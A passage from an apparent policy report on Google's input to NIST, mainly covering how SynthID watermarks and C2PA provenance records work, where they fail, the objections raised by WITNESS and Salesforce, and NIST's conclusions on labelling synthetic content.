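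It is unclear whether Google commented on either draft, and other groups have a stronger claim to have influenced these changes. SIIA objected that the July draft overlooked the limits of current methods, and wanted US AISI to label practices as "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. In January, US AISI added a note that the state of the science might prevent developers from fully achieving some objectives. The AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy had very different aims and campaigned for stronger safety rules, but its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed changes that matched its earlier feedback.

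NIST accepted comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, after the order had been revoked. It does not seem to have published a final version. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), the journalist Jeremy Werner still called the document a draft and described the project as active as of August 2025. NIST therefore probably did not finish the misuse guidance while the order still required companies to report red-team results.

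Outside testing has continued under a May 5, 2026 agreement for CAISI, the renamed US AISI, to evaluate Google DeepMind's models before deployment. A government evaluator is independent of the developer and may be able to draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack. The agreement is also easier to reconcile with Google's 2024 advice than a general recommendation for outside red-teaming would be, because Google can negotiate access for one evaluator without accepting that outside testing is needed for every release.

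## Labelling and tracing AI-generated content

In the RFI, NIST also asked how to authenticate, label and detect synthetic content. Google's answer is unknown because the published accounts of its filing cover risk frameworks and testing but not watermarks, metadata or platforms' duties.

Google did explain its views elsewhere. In a statement to the US Senate, Google's Dave Vorhaus introduced SynthID, then an experimental watermarking tool, as a way to make content more trustworthy. In *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, a case study published by the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, Google recommended prominent labels when deceptive content could do serious harm, but warned that a simple "made or edited with AI" label can leave people worse at judging what to trust. The warning is plausible, since the same label could appear on a faked riot and on a holiday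 photo with a tidied background.

### How SynthID and C2PA work

Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a signal in the content itself. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) lists SynthID for images, audio and video among watermarks that use machine learning. Developers of such a watermark train one system to make changes too subtle for people to notice, and usually a second system to detect them. In an image, the pattern typically runs through the whole picture, so overwriting a few known pixels doesn't erase it. Any watermark detector will sometimes miss a real watermark or report one that isn't there.

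Text needs a different method, because changing even one word may be noticeable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a simple scheme, a formula uses the preceding words to sort the possible next tokens into green and red lists, and the model chooses green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the formula can count the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, 200 tokens of ordinary text will contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so 140 would be very strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-token sentence the same proportion is 14, which ordinary text would reach about one time in 17, so short texts are hard to classify. SynthID's text version seems to belong to this broad family, according to NIST.

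The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a free standard for attaching a record to a file. The record can include which tool made an image, when, and what edits followed. The tool digitally signs the image and the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether either has changed since. A third party, called a certificate authority, confirms who owns the key, and C2PA keeps a list of authorities it trusts. The signature proves only that the signer endorsed the record, which may still be wrong. For example, a camera could sign a photo that its own AI had already altered.

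### One image, from generator to screenshot

Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a flooded street and adds a SynthID watermark, a signed C2PA record and a visible "AI-generated" caption. At first the C2PA record is the most informative of the three, because it can show which tool made the picture and when. The watermark shows that the picture came from a generator that uses SynthID, but doesn't show any later edits.

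The user posts the picture on a social network. Many platforms strip at least some metadata from uploads, partly to protect privacy. If the platform removes the C2PA record, a viewer can recover it only from an outside database, by looking up a fingerprint of the image or an identifier hidden in a watermark. Such databases were not widespread when NIST wrote its report. The SynthID watermark should survive the platform's compression, but the viewer needs access to a detector to find it.

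When someone crops a picture to remove its caption, editing software that supports the C2PA standard can add the crop to any C2PA record still attached and sign the record again. Other software may leave the old record in place. The signature then no longer matches, so a viewer can tell that something changed but not what. In its reply to the RFI, *Request for Information Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), the human rights organization WITNESS, which helps people use video, described watermarks like SynthID as increasingly robust to cropping, filters, color changes and compression. However, a very tight crop leaves less of the signal to detect, and the watermark can't show that anyone cropped the picture.

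Finally, a reader takes a screenshot, which copies the pixels into a new file without the C2PA record. OpenAI has acknowledged that uploads and screenshots can remove C2PA metadata, according to Weatherbed's *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems*. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels. Neither technique can establish whether the street flooded, but if the detector finds the watermark, the reader learns that the picture is probably AI-generated. If the detector finds nothing, the picture could be a real photograph, the output of a generator without SynthID, or a watermarked image that has been changed too much.

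### Google joins C2PA

Google joined C2PA's steering committee on February 8, 2024, six days after it filed its comments with NIST. According to Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads*, Google hoped to influence the standard's development and encourage other companies to adopt it. Google presented C2PA as a complement to SynthID, which makes sense because the two fail in different ways. OpenAI and Meta announced their own plans to use C2PA metadata the same week.

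Google was probably already preparing to join when it wrote the filing, but that doesn't show that it recommended C2PA to NIST.

Matt Medved of the media company NowMedia told Axios that bad actors could easily strip or swap C2PA metadata, and that only a blockchain's permanent ledger could give real confidence. A ledger would make the record harder to alter but would not ensure that its entries were accurate. An unchangeable record could also be dangerous because, as WITNESS had warned NIST a week earlier, it might prevent someone from blurring the face of a person who needs protection.

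### Objections from Salesforce and WITNESS

Axios reported that Salesforce told NIST not to rely on watermarking as the primary way to detect AI-generated content, and asked it to study other methods, including retrieval. With retrieval, an AI company stores everything its model produces and checks whether a suspicious item closely matches anything stored. This needs no hidden signal that an attacker could remove. But the company must keep its users' output, which is a serious privacy drawback, and it can recognize only what its own models made.

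WITNESS warned that a reliable system for tracing content could also expose the people who make it, including those who need anonymity, such as survivors of domestic violence. It wanted records to describe how content was made, but not who made it or in which country. It accepted that the law might sometimes require signed metadata on AI content, but argued that recording the history of other content should always be voluntary. It also feared that audiences would distrust a citizen journalist who avoided these tools for safety reasons, while a state-sponsored television channel gained credibility by using them.

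These concerns carry extra weight because WITNESS is a C2PA member and co-chairs its task force on threats and harms. WITNESS credited the standard for not requiring people to disclose their identity, but worried that this protection could weaken as more companies and governments adopted the standard.

WITNESS runs a Deepfake Rapid Response Force, which analyzes suspicious media at fact-checkers' request and had received nearly 30 cases. Audio was especially hard to analyze, partly because analysts sometimes had to train their tools on genuine recordings of the speaker first, and the tools worked poorly in languages other than English. Many other suspicious items turned out to be crude edits or real footage in a false context. A watermark detector would not have caught the real footage, so WITNESS asked for better ways to search for a video's original source.

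Google's filing contains no known reply to either group. Google's vice president for trust and safety later wrote in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* (Richardson, 2024) that there was "no silver bullet solution for all content online", which is close to Salesforce's position. Richardson also described a new version of the C2PA standard that better resists tampering, but this does not address WITNESS's worry about surveillance.

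### What NIST concluded

NIST released a draft of its synthetic content report on April 29, 2024, took comments until June 2, and published the final version in November. The draft's main caveat was that no technique was a comprehensive solution, which the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, quoted in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024). The final version has a similar statement.

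NIST reviewed watermarks, metadata, detection and labels, and found significant weaknesses in all of them.

Researchers have found ways to remove most current watermarks. For images, an attacker can add noise to destroy the watermark, then use AI to clean up the picture. Researchers have proved mathematically that this works against any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. For text, an attacker can have another model paraphrase it. Repeated paraphrasing cut detection rates to as low as 20% for passages of about 225 words, although in practical settings paraphrasing did little to hide texts longer than about 400 words. Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one experiment, detectors classified 80% of the forged texts as carrying another model's watermark. Forgery could let someone dismiss a genuine document as AI-generated, or blame a company for material its model never produced.

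NIST asked in the RFI what changes when anyone can download a model. Watermarking becomes less reliable, because the software that runs the model usually adds the watermark, and a user with the source code can switch that step off without retraining the model.

C2PA's main weakness was a lack of testing. Most of the evaluation was C2PA's own study of possible harms, which did not measure how well the standard works. Some outside experts were concerned about the standard's security and complexity. For example, a camera that signs photos offline has to store its secret key, and a thief who extracts the key could sign fake photos.

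Detectors that look for traces of AI rather than a watermark did poorly on unfamiliar generators. One 2023 paper reported 61% to 70% accuracy on images from such generators, where guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of real and fake. Text detectors also flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by native speakers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real photos would flag 10,000 in every million, so some researchers prefer to fix a very low false alarm rate and measure how many fakes the detector still catches.

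Labels can also reduce trust in honest media. In one study, people who saw provenance information marked as incomplete or falsified trusted even honest media less than if they had seen none. This supports Google's caution about labels. It is also a problem for C2PA, because ordinary uploads and edits often leave records incomplete.

NIST did not endorse SynthID, C2PA or any other product. It set no minimum accuracy for detectors, since the right level depends on what people use them for, and left regulation outside its report's scope. It called the division of labeling work between creators and distributors an open question. WITNESS had wanted every company, from model developers to platforms, to share responsibility so that the burden would not fall on ordinary viewers. NIST's restraint was reasonable given the evidence, but a platform could strip metadata from every upload and still follow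 the report.

NIST did half of what Salesforce wanted. It did not treat watermarking as the primary method, but it mentioned retrieval only in a footnote, leaving it to future work because nobody had studied its effectiveness, scalability or privacy effects in enough depth.

### Google's influence on the report

NIST's clearest overlap with Google's filing concerns child sexual abuse material. NIST acknowledged that the laws against it make safeguards harder to develop and test, and Google had wanted guidance on this kind of legal limit. This is weak evidence that Google influenced NIST, because the RFI had already raised the subject and Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, had also responded.

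NIST also supported international standards, as Google and many others had asked. C2PA, its member Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc filed their own comments, so NIST had sources other than Google on both provenance metadata and watermarking.

Google may have commented on the draft. NIST's index of comments has an unnamed entry, dated June 2, directly after Georgetown University. Google would fit there alphabetically, but so would many others. Google may also have had some influence through C2PA, which commented on May 31, when Google was on its steering committee.

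### SynthID and C2PA in 2026

In 2024 NIST thought most of these approaches might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. Google has moved faster. By 2026 it supported C2PA on its Pixel phones and was adding checks for AI content to Search and Chrome, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. Users can ask "Is this AI?" about a picture on the screen.

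WITNESS complained in 2024 that watermarks did not work across companies. That has improved because OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generation company ElevenLabs are adopting Google's SynthID watermark, according to SecurityBrief. Google is also offering a detection service to trusted partners for uses such as fact-checking and preventing insurance fraud.

Tech Newsday reported that Google has not opened that service to everyone, partly to avoid helping people evade detection. An attacker with unlimited access could keep altering an image until the detector missed it. But the restriction also lets Google decide who can check images in bulk, and a small newsroom may find it harder than an insurer to become a trusted partner.

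Google says it has put SynthID watermarks on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years' worth of audio, according to Times of AI. Those totals don't measure how often a detector can still find the watermark after an upload, a crop and a screenshot.
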